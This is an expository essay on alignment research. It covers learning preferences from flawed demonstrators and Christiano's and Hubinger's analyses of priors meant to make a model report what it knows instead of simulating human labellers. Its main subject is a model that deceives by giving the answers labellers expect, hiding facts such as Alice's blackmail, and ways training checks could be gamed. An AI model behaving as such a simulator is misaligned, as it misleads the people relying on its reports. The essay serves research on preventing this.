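The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Twelve simulated demonstrators, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to random errors, provided 8,000 examples of behaviour per experiment. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also tested how well each planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

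| Method | Reward earned, average of all demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume random slips only | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Start near optimal, then learn both parts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
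| Learn both parts with no second assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows the theorem's problem in a trained network. The method with no second assumption predicted actions best, but acting on the reward it inferred earned about as much as acting on a random reward.

Both methods with a second assumption did better on average than assuming a fixed planner. But the neural network only approximated planning, which lowered the reward considerably. For the optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact planning algorithm raised the reward earned to 98.1%. However, the exact algorithm earned only 8.7% when the same demonstrator made random slips. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. The experiment was also easier than real life, since each simulated demonstrator had the same bias in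 every task.

### Predicting behaviour without inferring preferences

This ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting what a person will do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the theorem's authors, compares it to the choice between general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. Both theories make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on behaviour, but an AI system that maximised one set of preferences might act very differently from one that maximised the other.

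A forecaster can leave out the reward and look for a program that generates the behaviour. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ROTE. A language model is given a short record of someone's actions and writes 30 Python programs that might explain them. Each program's prior weight is the probability the language model gave to its text. This is only loosely a simplicity prior, although the instructions ask for short code. ROTE then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, allowing for a small chance that the person departs from the program, and averages the programs' predictions.

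Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with coloured blocks, on ten scripted agents and on people acting out the same scripts. They also tested it on AI agents doing chores in a simulated house. The baselines included asking a language model directly for the next action, and AutoToM, which infers beliefs and goals, then works out the best action. The table gives each method's best accuracy across the language models and settings they tried.

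| Test | ROTE | Asking directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household agents, next action | 54% | 33% | 5% |

Guessing at random among the six actions in the grid world would score about 17%, so the baselines learned almost nothing about the people. ROTE also beat behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy actions from many examples, on all three tests. It predicted people about as well as other people did, though people made better predictions on tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence against modelling goals, because AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, which probably couldn't run it properly. Shorter programs tended to predict better, even though ROTE didn't score programs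 by length.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) applied program inference to people's mistakes on puzzles. In each puzzle, a person infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A language model edited a correct program for each puzzle, and the researchers kept the edited versions that exactly reproduced a person's wrong answer. These programs accounted for 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs for wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct ones. When the same procedure aimed at the right answer, the edited programs were 5% shorter. People therefore seem to settle for rules that are too simple.

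When the method could reproduce a person's wrong answer, it typically found two different programs that did so. If the programs give different outputs on another grid, the person's answer there could show which one fits better. But no further answer could distinguish a reward and planner from their negated versions.

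## A prior that rewards agreement between honest and imitative answers

If two explanations both predict every answer a labeller would give, collecting more answers can't separate them. In May 2021 Paul Christiano proposed a three-step plan that begins by changing the prior. A direct translator is long because it has to describe how language works. Under the new prior, that description also helps to specify the people in the world model, so the model doesn't have to include the same bits twice.

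### Alice's evening

Christiano's example is a model that sees a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" Labellers who have found out what happened next write the training answers. If someone is blackmailing Alice and the world model represents this correctly, a direct translator mentions the blackmail when a user asks about her evening, or at least gives answers from which the user could work it out. A human simulator answers as the labellers would, so it describes an ordinary evening if the blackmailer has left no trace that they would notice.

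One of Christiano's two reasons to expect the simulator is that it takes fewer bits to specify than the translator. The world model must already represent how people use language to predict their answers, and the translator's rules for putting the world model into words partly repeat that information. Christiano wanted to specify language first instead, and work out much of what people say from that.

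Under an ordinary simplicity prior, the translator might reuse the understanding of language found in the world model's representation of people, but *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes two cases in which this fails. If the world model represents people neuron by neuron, the meanings of words may be hard to extract. If it represents their reasoning in words, a translator that copies this reasoning also copies their mistakes and ends up behaving like a human simulator.

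The other reason is that labellers make mistakes, and the simulator predicts them. Suppose an improved prior gave the translator a 9,000-bit advantage. If each mistaken label reduces that advantage by 10 bits, 900 mistakes cancel it. A training set of a million labels contains that many if the labellers are wrong about once in 1,100 answers. With enough such data, the simulator becomes more probable than the translator under any prior.

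### Drawing the people last

The first step of the plan replaces the simplicity prior with a two-stage prior. The model has two heads that answer the same questions from one world model, and the prior generates it like this:

1. Draw both heads and part of the world model. This part contains no facts about how people answer questions.
2. Draw the rest of the world model, including those facts.
3. Compare the two heads on every question in the training set. If they disagree anywhere, keep what step 1 produced and repeat step 2.

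The learner then uses the first head's answers to find the draws that most probably led to the observed labels. The procedure does not require either head to be a translator. Christiano claims that a model with one translator and one simulator is no longer at a disadvantage.

He supported this by counting bits. He assumed that the complete world model takes N bits (say, a trillion), a simulator head takes 1,000 bits, and a translator head takes 10,000.

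| Model | Bits before redrawing | Bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, plain simplicity prior | N + 1,000 | none | N + 1,000 |
| Translator, plain simplicity prior | N + 10,000 | none | N + 10,000 |
| Both heads, no redrawing | N + 11,000 | none | N + 11,000 |
| Both heads, two-stage prior | N + 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

The gap of 9,000 bits in the first two rows is less than a hundred-millionth of the model's length, but it makes the simulator 2^9,000 times more probable. In the last row, the first draw covers both heads and half the world model, and the second covers the other half:

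(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

Redrawing saves −log₂ a bits, where a is the fraction of second draws in which the heads agree on the training set. The simulator head outputs what the labeller in the world model would write, but the first draw left that labeller unspecified, and the second draw fills in a labeller at random. Almost all random labellers write nonsense or use "train" for something else. On a large and varied training set, the heads agree only if the labeller uses words the way the translator head does.

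Christiano estimated how rare such labellers are by treating a random labeller as another way of drawing a language. A head that uses language correctly takes 10,000 bits to specify, so a random head does so with probability 2^(−10,000). If a random labeller is equally likely to use language correctly, one in 2^10,000 second draws passes, which saves 10,000 bits. In that case the translator has already specified the labeller's language, and the second draw only has to specify the labeller's other properties.

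The estimate depends on the training set. If every question were about chairs, a labeller who counted chairs correctly but used "blackmail" to mean a birthday party would pass the test, and the saving would cover only numbers and furniture. The labels must also be correct, because a realistic labeller who answers a training question wrongly disagrees with the translator and so fails the test.

Random labellers might also be better at language than random heads. Christiano's deliberately silly example is a world model that simulates physics from the Big Bang until creatures with language take over. Almost any world that reaches this point contains competent speakers, so the heads agree more often and the saving shrinks. If one labeller in 2^6,000 used language correctly, the two-headed model would total N + 5,000 bits, and the simulator would again be ahead by 4,000 bits. Christiano thought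 such cases would be harmless when combined with iterated amplification, in which people answer hard questions with help from copies of the model, but he gave no argument for this.

Even when everything goes well, the saving is limited. One way to make the heads agree is to build a copy of the translator inside the second half of the world model and have the simulated labeller consult it. This takes about 10,000 bits, so at least about one in 2^10,000 second draws must pass. The two-headed model can therefore recover the bits needed to specify its translator, but no more. Christiano concluded that this step could remove the prior's bias towards the simulator but not create one towards the translator.

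A plain simplicity prior could achieve the same compression in principle. A short program could contain the two heads, half the world model, and an instruction to search for a second half that makes the heads agree. But the program would have to run that enormous search for every question. The two-stage prior moves the search into training, and Christiano wrote down a training loss meant to make this feasible for neural networks.

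### Why redrawing one part changes the odds

Adam Scherlis later restated the idea without any machine learning. Split a model into a first part a and a second part b, with a prior p(a, b), and let G be a test that a pair either passes or fails. Draw a once, then redraw b until the pair passes. The resulting distribution is

p_G(a, b) = p(a, b) / p(G | a)

for pairs that pass, and zero for the rest. Here p(G | a) is the probability that a random second part passes, given a. The formula follows directly from the procedure, which picks a with probability p(a) and then a passing b with probability p(b | a)/p(G | a).

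The procedure redraws only b, so the divisor depends on a. A first part a gains more from the division when fewer second parts b satisfy it.

For example, suppose a first part that contains only a simulator has weight 1/4, and a first part that contains a translator and checks it against a simulator has weight 1/32. There are eight equally likely models of the labeller, and exactly one is right. The simulator alone accepts all eight, because there is no second answer to compare with its own. The translator agrees with the simulator only if the model of the labeller is the right one.

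| First part | Weight | Labellers that pass | With the right labeller, before redrawing | With the right labeller, after redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | 1/4 | 8 of 8 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Translator checked against simulator | 1/32 | 1 of 8 | 1/256 | 1/32 |

Before the change, the simulator with the right labeller is eight times as probable as its rival, and afterwards the two are equally probable. The simulator's other seven labellers keep their weight at first, but training data eliminate them because they give wrong predictions. If two of the eight labellers had made the heads agree, the translator's pairing would have reached only 1/64, and the simulator would still have been twice as probable.

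One reader compared the two first parts to a door with a complicated lock and a door that opens with a push. Very few keys fit the lock, so a description of the lock is also a good description of the key, whereas nearly anything can push the other door open.

Scherlis noted that the same method could find the second-simplest solution to a problem. Suppose the simplest solution takes 20 bits and the next one 30, and both need the same 50-bit component to work. The procedure draws two solutions, then redraws the component until they give the same outputs on a set of tests. It accepts the result if at least one of them passes the tests. Drawing the simplest solution twice takes about 70 bits, since the second copy adds almost nothing. Redrawing saves no bits in this case, because identical solutions agree whatever the component is. Drawing one of each takes 100 bits. If only one component in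 2^40 makes them agree, redrawing saves 40 bits and the total falls to 60, so the procedure favors the mixed pair.

The mixed pair wins whenever the saving is larger than the length of the second solution. A trivial rewording of the first solution therefore doesn't count as a different one, since it would agree with the first for every component and save nothing. The procedure doesn't reveal which solution is which. Scherlis suggested testing it on image recognition, to find the second-simplest way to recognise a dog. In Christiano's case the second solution is the translator, and the saving can't exceed the translator's length, so the best available result is a tie.

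The first part of a trained model can also set its own conditions. For example, it can make the heads disagree whenever the world model contradicts itself. Any condition that is short to state and hard to satisfy brings a similar saving. Hubinger used this in several attacks on the prior.

### Breaking the tie

To favour the translator, Christiano's second step adds examples that a simple simulator gets wrong. It uses two ways of labelling. In simple labelling, a person in the scene answers a question about what is happening. In complex labelling, investigators collect camera footage, many witnesses' answers and computer records, then work out the best answer they can, perhaps with help from AI systems. They can also label invented scenes, such as an evening produced by a generative model on which Alice receives threats that her neighbour knows nothing about. The investigators could read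 the messages.

A small dataset contains only questions on which simple labelling seems to give the right answer. A large dataset contains the same questions plus some on which simple labelling fails and complex labelling catches the mistake. Christiano suggested adding about one of these for every ten questions in the small dataset. The two heads must agree on the small dataset, and the first head must predict the labels in the large one.

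Each head can now be a translator, a simulator of simple labelling or a simulator of complex labelling, which makes nine possible pairs. Christiano supposed that a translator takes 10,000 bits, a simulator of simple labelling 1,000 and a simulator of complex labelling 2,000. In the table, s is the number of bits saved when the two kinds of simulator agree.

| First head | Second head | Total length | Fits the large dataset? |
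|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Simple simulator | N + 1,000 | Yes |
| Translator | Complex simulator | N + 2,000 | Yes |
| Translator | Translator | N + 10,000 | Yes |
| Complex simulator | Simple simulator | at least N + 2,000 − s | Yes |
| Complex simulator | Complex simulator | N + 2,000 | Yes |
| Complex simulator | Translator | N + 2,000 | Yes |
| Simple simulator | Any of the three | not needed | No |

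As long as s is below 1,000, the shortest pair that fits is the one in the first row, whose first head answers honestly. The simple simulator can't be the first head because it repeats the mistakes that complex labelling corrected. If it gives each corrected label a probability of one in a thousand, a hundred such cases add a penalty of 1,000 bits. The simulator can still be the second head, where it only has to match the translator on the small dataset.

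A common suggestion for preventing deception is to include examples of it in training and label them very carefully. But the model may learn to predict the careful labellers, and nobody can supply examples that those labellers get wrong. Christiano's plan has the same problem, but it makes predicting the labellers require a more complex simulator. That simulator is 1,000 bits longer than the simple one, and this difference is the honest pair's only advantage.

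Christiano called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic", and the table shows how much depends on them. He expected the complex simulator to be longer mainly because careful labellers would have help from AI systems as large as the model itself. A model can't easily run a full copy of itself as a small part of its own computation, so it would need a cleverer method, such as working out the equilibrium of a game between several similar systems. He worried most that the simple simulator might need equally complicated tricks to run fast enough, which would remove the difference in length.

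The value of s is another guess. Christiano expected the two kinds of labelling to agree for almost any labeller the second draw could produce, because careful investigators usually accept what a witness says. Knowing when they would overrule the witness gives some information about people, but far less than knowing how language works. But if s were 1,500, the dishonest pair in the fourth row could total N + 500 bits and would beat the honest pair.

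### Labels the model can tell are wrong

The argument so far assumes that the translator agrees with every label. But the careful labellers may also overlook some mistakes, and the complex simulator may predict these oversights. At ten bits each, a hundred of them would cancel the honest pair's 1,000-bit lead. Since nobody can produce perfect labels, the third step aims only to avoid labels that the information in the model shows to be wrong.

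In the example of the photograph with the hidden chair, if the world model contains no fourth chair, a translator and a simulator both answer "three", so the wrong label does not favour the simulator. The label favours the simulator only if the world model represents both the chair and why the labeller missed it. But a model that represents all this may be able to explain the mistake when someone asks.

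Christiano therefore suggested replacing written answers with comparisons. The model produces two answers, and labellers add the comparison to the training data only if they are confident that one is better. If the answers are "Alice will take the train" and "Alice will stay because someone is threatening her", labellers who can't rule out the threat would record nothing. A bad comparison enters the data only if they confidently reject a good answer. They can also question the model first, and they can leave a comparison out if they find the model's account of their mistake plausible, even if they don't believe it.

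Comparisons also help because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. A model trained to reproduce the labellers' exact text has to predict which phrasing they would choose, which favours a detailed simulation of the labellers even when they make no factual mistakes. When a reader asked whether simple and complex labels had to match exactly, Christiano said they did, because otherwise the simulator would fit the data better. He thought the most likely way to make them match was to judge only when one answer was clearly better.

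A model might learn to invent plausible stories about how its labellers went wrong. Christiano accepted that this training wouldn't penalise such a model, but argued that it wouldn't reward it either, so the outcome would depend on the prior. He also recommended collecting no data in situations where a capable adversary is trying to mislead the labellers. A model answering questions today only needs its past training data to be free of such deception, even if someone starts deceiving people tomorrow. To reduce the remaining errors, he mentioned combining several models and building stronger labelling systems from weaker ones, but described these as hopes more than algorithms.

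### Objections from readers

One reader asked why the two heads wouldn't become identical, since a copy is the simplest way to make them agree. They might under the first step alone. Two simple simulators agree for every labeller and save no bits, but they take only about N + 1,000 bits, the same as the honest pair. The second step is supposed to exclude them because neither fits the large dataset.

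In the discussion of Hubinger's version, another reader argued that requiring equal answers must amount to drawing one head and copying it. Hubinger replied that the heads share a world model with a gap in it. The first draw can fix two different functions, and the second draw fills the gap with a labeller for whom both functions give the same answers. The same reader asked whether this would limit the model to what people already know. It doesn't, because the heads have to agree only on questions that people answer correctly. The translator and the simulator can give different answers to a question about Alice's blackmailer.

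Amadori questioned whether agreement saves 10,000 bits, arguing that the 9,000-bit difference between the heads measures how much rarer truthful people are in the world model than people in general. Agreement would then save only 9,000 bits, the honest pair would take N + 2,000, and the simulator would remain 2^1,000 times more probable. Christiano answered that a head's length doesn't measure how common a kind of person is. The simulator's 1,000 bits specify how to look up what a person says, which is unrelated to the chance that a random person says something correct. He added that an honest person and an honest model still give different answers whenever the person is mistaken.

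Christiano's reply is right about the arithmetic, but the 10,000 comes from assuming that random heads and random labellers are equally good at language, which nobody has shown. Amadori's figure shows that a saving 10% too small leaves the translator with almost no weight, so the match has to be nearly exact.

A more philosophical objection was that the plan never defines a "real answer". The reader argued that labels come from people, so any real answer is ultimately a human one, and that words are ambiguous anyway. For example, "no one entered the data centre" could be a sensible reply to a question about burglars even if an authorised employee went in. Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but he thought some cases were clear without one. If an intruder entered the data centre, took control of the surveillance logs and erased the evidence,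 "no one entered" is wrong, even though a person who trusted the logs would say it.

I find this reply sufficient for the first step, which needs a training set of clear cases rather than a definition. Developers can leave out questions whose meaning is disputed. The reply is less reassuring about what happens afterwards, because a translator trained on clear cases still has to settle the unclear ones, and the labels give no guidance on how.

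Christiano expected few details of the plan to survive. Seven months later, he and his co-authors explained in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why they had turned to a harder case. The two-stage prior deals with a simulator that reuses the people in the world model. But a simulator that contains its own description of a person can also be shorter than the translator, particularly if the world model is very large or represents things in ways unfamiliar to people.

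Invented numbers show why the two-stage prior doesn't help much there. Suppose a complete description of how the labeller answers takes 100,000 bits, and a translator for an unfamiliar world model takes a million. At least one second draw in about 2^100,000 produces the right labeller, so agreement can save at most about 100,000 bits. That leaves the translator at a 900,000-bit disadvantage. Christiano and his co-authors pointed out more generally that both ways of answering fully determine what the person says, so both compress the people in the world model equally well. To make up the difference, the translator would also have to help describe the rest of the world model.

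## Requiring agreement on every possible input

Two months after Christiano published his plan, Evan Hubinger tried to find flaws in its first step. His write-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, sets out the analysis as a contest. A defender proposes an honest model and a prior that developers could plausibly build into machine learning. An attacker then looks for an unintended model that is more probable under this prior. If the direct translator ties with the human simulator, the defender wins, because Christiano's second step could break the tie. Hubinger considered only models that fit every training label, so which model is more probable depends only on the prior.

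After Christiano's version failed, Hubinger tried requiring agreement on every possible input, not only those in the training set. This stopped the worst attack but allowed another that was about as bad.

### A check inside the model

The translator and the simulator in the contest share a world model and a deduction step and differ only in their output functions, f+ and f−. For the room with the hidden chair, the deduction step might derive "there are four chairs" and "asked how many chairs there are, the labeller writes three". The translator's f+ uses the first statement, and the simulator's f− uses the second.

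In the honest model, the first draw supplies f+, f− and a world model with a gap where the people should be. The second draw fills the gap with H, a model of the people. Redrawing H until f+ and f− agree gives a total length of

length(world without people) + length(f+) + length(f−) + length(H) − bits saved.

A plain simulator needs only the complete world model and f−. If describing the people separately takes no extra bits, the honest model ties with the simulator when

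bits saved = length(f+),

which is 10,000 bits in Christiano's example.

If any m-bit second part passes the test, a random draw passes with probability at least 2^(−m), so the test saves at most m bits. Hubinger's calculations mostly treat this limit as the actual saving. Christiano conjectured that the error is never more than a constant factor, but nobody had proved it. Either way, the defender needs every short description of the people to fail the test.

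Hubinger then simplified the setup by replacing the second answering head, which matters only for the comparison, with a check head that prints "pass" or "fail". The prior repeats the second draw until the check head prints "pass" on every training question. This is equivalent to the old version because a check head can test whether f+ and f− give the same answer. Conversely, any check head can be replaced with a second answering head that copies the first head's answer on a pass and gives a different answer on a fail.

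The new version makes a weakness easier to see. The first draw also supplies the check, so no developer decides what it tests. A first part can impose any condition on the second part, using only the bits needed to describe that condition. If a 500-bit check passes one in 2^50,000 second parts, the model saves 49,500 bits overall. Agreement between honest and human answers is one such condition, but an attacker can look for a simulator with a better one.

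A reader asked what prevents a check that always prints "pass", since no check could be shorter. Nothing prevents it, but such a check saves no bits, because a simulator with it is just the plain simulator that the honest model has to match.

### Predicting half of each training input

The most damaging attack on Christiano's version moves the whole world model into the second draw. The first draw supplies only f−, the deduction step and a check. The check splits each training input in two and passes if the world model, given one half, predicts the other half with certainty. Hubinger called this dataset conditioning.

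Suppose each input is a few days of video from Alice's street. To pass, a world model must predict the last day of every training video from the earlier days. Hardly any world model can do this, and those that can must share most of their content with the right one. The redrawing therefore supplies nearly all of the world model's trillion bits, while the instruction to split each video in two takes only a few bits to specify.

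The defender can give the honest model the same check, requiring f+ and f− to agree, but this saves almost no additional bits. A world model that predicts a day of Alice's life already represents how she talks. Its people use language correctly, so the two output functions agree on the training questions almost automatically. The honest model does better without f− and the agreement check, but f+ is still 9,000 bits longer than f−, the same disadvantage the translator had under the plain simplicity prior.

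Hubinger thought this attack was probably the most fatal one for Christiano's version. He attributed it to the prior's dependence on the training inputs. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the prior is fixed before the data arrive, so a program can't raise its prior probability by requiring another part of the model to fit the data.

### Checking every input

The repair removes the training set from the prior:

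1. Draw the first part from a simplicity prior.
2. Draw the second part from the simplicity prior, given the first part. Redraw it until the check head prints "pass" for every possible input and every possible question.
3. Update on the training data by Bayes' rule.

The agreement must hold on every possible input, including all the video files that nobody will ever record. Hubinger suggested training an adversary to search for failures.

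Predicting half of each input no longer works as a check. Among all possible videos, the same first half occurs with every possible second half, so no world model can predict them all with certainty. If the first part contained this check, no second part would pass it. The attacker has to exempt unrealistic inputs, and so needs a test for which inputs are real. To judge whether a video could have come from Alice's street, the test has to represent how trains, neighbours and Alice behave, which is what the world model is for. If the test takes about as many bits as the world model, the attacker gains nothing. Hubinger still worried about a shorter test that picks out only some real inputs, such as documents with a valid cryptographic signature.

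The new requirement is also a problem for the honest model. Christiano could leave questions that people get wrong out of his training set, but the set of all possible inputs includes the room with the hidden chair. A check that required agreement in this room would reject the true model of the labeller and accept only models of people who never overlook a chair. The honest model's check therefore has to print "pass" both when f+ and f− agree and when the person can't be expected to understand the question.

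The word "should" matters because the exception can't simply cover the questions that the person actually gets wrong. Those are the questions on which f+ and f− disagree, so the check would pass whether or not the answers agreed. Every model of a person would pass, and the check would save no bits. The model needs some other way to recognise a question that people should understand, such as testing whether all the chairs are in plain view.

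This test of understanding also takes bits to specify, and the honest model has few to spare. Agreement can save no more than the length of f+, so every bit in the test puts the honest model one bit behind. Christiano's second step gave the honest pair a lead of 1,000 bits. If this lead survives the change of prior, the honest pair would stay ahead with a 200-bit test but not with a 1,500-bit one.

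Hubinger's defender assumed that the test was short, which he flagged as sketchy. He had no satisfactory way to define the test, but he thought this problem was the most likely to disappear by itself, because it seems intuitively that a short definition should exist.

### Dividing the model between the draws

The defender also assumed that separating the people from the rest of the world model takes no extra bits. Whether it does depends on how the prior measures simplicity. Christiano's post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), treats the training of a neural network as a search that prefers weights close to the initial ones, with a penalty equal to the squared distance. If w₀ stands for the initial weights, w₁ for the weights after the first draw and w₂ for the final weights, training should maximise

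L(w₂) − |w₁ − w₀|² − |w₂ − w₁|² − λC(w₂) − log ∫ exp(−|w − w₁|² − λC(w)) dw.

L measures how well the first head predicts the labels. The two squared distances are the prior. C is the average disagreement between the heads, and λ is a large number that heavily penalizes disagreement. The last term accounts for the bits saved. If few settings of the weights near w₁ make the heads agree, the integral is small and the score goes up.

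Suppose the final weights lie at a distance of 10 from the initial ones. The two draws can divide this distance in different ways:

| Distance covered by each draw | L2 penalty (sum of squares) | L1 penalty (sum of distances) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50 | 10 |
| 9 and 1 | 82 | 10 |

The L2 penalty favors models that divide their content evenly between the draws. The people may be a small part of the world model, so an honest model that leaves only the people for the second draw could lose to a rival just because its split is uneven. Christiano avoided this by leaving half of the world model for the second draw. An L1 penalty, which adds up plain distances, doesn't have this problem.

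Hubinger called this the bit-splitting problem. He doubted that either penalty describes very well what real networks tend to learn. He suggested using a network that can grow during training, with a penalty proportional to its size, so that there is no advantage in the two parts being the same size. He didn't expect this to be very difficult to build.

The order of the prior's draws also matters. One reader worked out the case where the first draw fixes the whole world model and the second supplies the two heads. Both heads must then compute the same function, so the prior has to produce that function twice, which squares its probability. In Christiano's numbers, two translators take 20,000 bits and two simulators take 2,000, which doubles the translator's disadvantage to 18,000 bits. Hubinger agreed with the calculation for that case, but his honest model uses a different arrangement.

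### Requiring a world model without contradictions

Another attack still works when agreement is required on all inputs. The first draw again supplies f− and leaves the second to supply the whole world model, but the check now prints "pass" only if the deduction step never derives a contradiction. This condition takes few bits to state, and most randomly drawn world models presumably contain contradictions.

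The defender again answers by using both conditions, consistency and agreement, but the two may overlap. For example, suppose Alice and a friend in a world model arrange by phone to meet at the station, and both turn up. It might be hard to keep such a world free of contradictions unless the words they use mean something. If so, people in consistent worlds already tend to use language correctly, and requiring them to agree with the translator saves fewer bits.

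The table uses invented numbers. N is the length of the world model, the consistency check takes 500 bits, and one world model in 2^50,000 passes it.

| Model | Bits before redrawing | Bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, no check | N + 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest model, agreement only | N + 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Simulator, consistency only | N + 1,500 | 50,000 | N − 48,500 |
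| Honest model, both conditions, no overlap | N + 11,500 | 60,000 | N − 48,500 |
| Honest model, both conditions, overlap of 3,000 bits | N + 11,500 | 57,000 | N − 45,500 |

If there is no overlap, the honest model is as probable as the simulator, but an overlap of 3,000 bits makes it 2^3,000 times less probable. Hubinger named this the composition problem, because the bits saved through agreement have to add up properly with any other bits a model can save. The defender has to show that no overlapping condition exists, since the attacker needs to find only one.

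The translator loses here because the prior draws it before conditioning on the world model being consistent. Hubinger therefore sketched a prior with several rounds of conditioning. An early round would select a consistent world model, and a later one would draw the translator, which could reuse the world model's information about language. In the table's last row, f+ might then take 7,000 bits instead of 10,000. Agreement would still save 7,000 bits, so the tie would return.

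This was only a sketch. Even with the rounds in the right order, Hubinger wasn't sure the saving would match the length of the translator. Each round would also have to keep only the partial models that some later draw could complete, and such a condition could be extremely difficult to build into machine learning.

### People who avoid awkward events

An attacker can also leave the first part of the honest model alone and change only the people. Hubinger's example is a human being who lives for a million years. Nobody in the training data does this, and a complete model of people would need many bits to describe how such a person behaves. A shorter model of people includes a rule that they never choose to live that long. The world model then never predicts the event, so nothing has to describe what people would do in it, and f+ and f− don't have to agree about it. The altered model fits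 the training data perfectly and is shorter than the intended one whenever

length(rule for avoiding the event) < length(behaviour during the event).

The translator in this model still reports what the world model represents, but the world model is wrong. If users would want to know about the avoided event, the translator reports that it won't happen. Hubinger thought this attack probably works on Christiano's version too, but is significantly worse when the check covers every input.

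Christiano had noticed a related danger, that training could make the heads agree by making the represented world dull. If nothing ever happens on Alice's street, "no" is the right answer to almost every question, and almost anyone would give it. He proposed using a stop-gradient to address this. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then changes the weights to reduce the loss. A stop-gradient treats some quantity as a fixed number in this calculation. Christiano wanted to treat the translator's answers this way when training the heads to agree, so that training could improve agreement only by changing the predicted human answers, and not by simplifying the world.

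Christiano felt "very uneasy" about this change. It made the algorithm look much more likely to work, but also harder to analyse, because he knew of no equivalent for a procedure that draws and redraws programs. Hubinger found one:

1. Draw the first part of the model from a simplicity prior.
2. Draw an old second part uniformly, so that every possible one is equally likely.
3. Draw a new second part from the simplicity prior. Redraw it until the simulator's answers, computed with the new part, match the translator's answers, computed with the old part. The match only has to hold on questions that a third head, called the guard, selects as ones people should understand.
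4. If the old and new parts differ, start again.

The uniform draw fixes the honest answers without favouring simple worlds. The redrawing can only change the predicted human answers to match the honest ones, so a new part in which nobody lives for a million years doesn't make agreement any easier.

By Hubinger's calculation, this gives the intended model a factor-of-two advantage. Avoiding an event now helps the attacker only if the omitted behaviour takes more than about twice as many bits as the rule for avoiding it. If the rule takes 100 bits, omitting 150 bits of behaviour no longer helps, but omitting 10,000 still does. Omitting a million years of human behaviour would surely still help too. Hubinger suspected that repeating the procedure could make the factor arbitrarily large, though he hadn't done the analysis.

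The uniform draw is probably impossible with neural networks. Choosing weights uniformly doesn't choose functions uniformly, because far more settings of the weights compute simple functions than complicated ones. Hubinger hoped that an ordinary stop-gradient would have the same effect as his procedure, but admitted he had no strong justification for this.

### People who understand nothing

Hubinger judged one attack essentially fatal to the all-inputs version. It exploits the test of understanding, which depends on statements derived from the world model, including statements about the people in it. The second draw supplies those people, so it can supply a person who understands nothing, a case Hubinger called "humans with rocks for brains". The test then exempts every question, and the check passes on every input, whatever f+ and f− answer.

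A trained model wouldn't normally contain such a person, because it has to predict people well enough to fit the training data. But the possibility of one reduces the number of bits the check saves. Suppose a person who understands nothing takes 50 bits to describe. Then at least one in 2^50 second draws passes the check, so the check saves at most 50 bits. The honest model takes at least N + 10,950 bits, even before counting the test of understanding, while the simulator takes N + 1,000, so the two-stage prior loses almost all of its benefit.

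Hubinger also described a variant that fits the data. The honest model answers questions about trains from its statements about trains, so it doesn't need to represent what people believe about them. It needs a detailed model of people only for questions about people. An attacker can therefore use realistic people for those questions and people who understand nothing for all the others, with a short test to choose between them. This removes most human beliefs about the world from the model, which could save many bits.

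The resampling procedure doesn't solve this problem. Hubinger saw a choice between two flawed checks. Checking only the training set allows dataset conditioning, while checking every input allows models of people who understand nothing. He knew of ways to make progress on the other attacks, though most were incomplete.

For this problem, Hubinger suggested defining the test of understanding without using a model of a person. The test only needs a reasonably large set of questions that people should always get right, such as questions about "basic" facts. It doesn't have to identify everything people understand. A person who understands nothing would get these questions wrong and fail the check. Hubinger thought a short definition of "basic" didn't seem that hard to find.

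It may be harder than he expected, because the check has to hold on every possible input. Suppose the definition includes the number of chairs in plain view. Some possible photograph contains an optical illusion that makes a normal labeller miscount them. The translator and the simulator disagree on that photograph, so the check rejects the correct model of the labeller. A stricter definition would exclude such cases, but it would take more bits. It might also cover so little of the language that agreement no longer saved the 10,000 bits the translator needs. A softer check that tolerated rare disagreements would help with the illusions, but attackers might be able to hide their own exceptions among the tolerated disagreements.

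### Questions with many honest answers

Hubinger's analysis assumes that each question has one honest answer, and a reader objected that most don't. "How many chairs are in this room?" does, but "How should I go about designing a chair?" has a huge number of true answers, and the best one depends on what the person asking cares about. To give the same answer as a human to questions like this, f+ has to choose the one the human would choose. The reader suspected that this amounts to predicting the human, in which case f+ would differ little from f−.

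Hubinger replied that the training set could consist of narrow questions on which f+ and f− always agree. Once developers were confident that the model had learned f+, they could use it for other questions and rely on it to generalise. He added that the hard part is ever gaining that confidence.

The reader was less optimistic about the generalisation, and doubted that agreement on narrow questions could save all the bits needed for a translator that handles open-ended ones. Physical law constrains facts so tightly that a model can learn a lot about them from sparse data, but nothing comparable seems to constrain what people find relevant or useful. Narrow questions might teach a model how to put a given statement into words, but that is much less than learning how to choose an answer from everything it could derive.

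The reader also asked what an honest answer should be when it depends on someone's state of mind. Nobody wants to rely on Alice's answers while she is being blackmailed, but it isn't clear whether mild anxiety, unusual optimism or slight distraction should count as distortions. This problem doesn't arise for a simulator, because it gives whatever answer Alice would give in that state.

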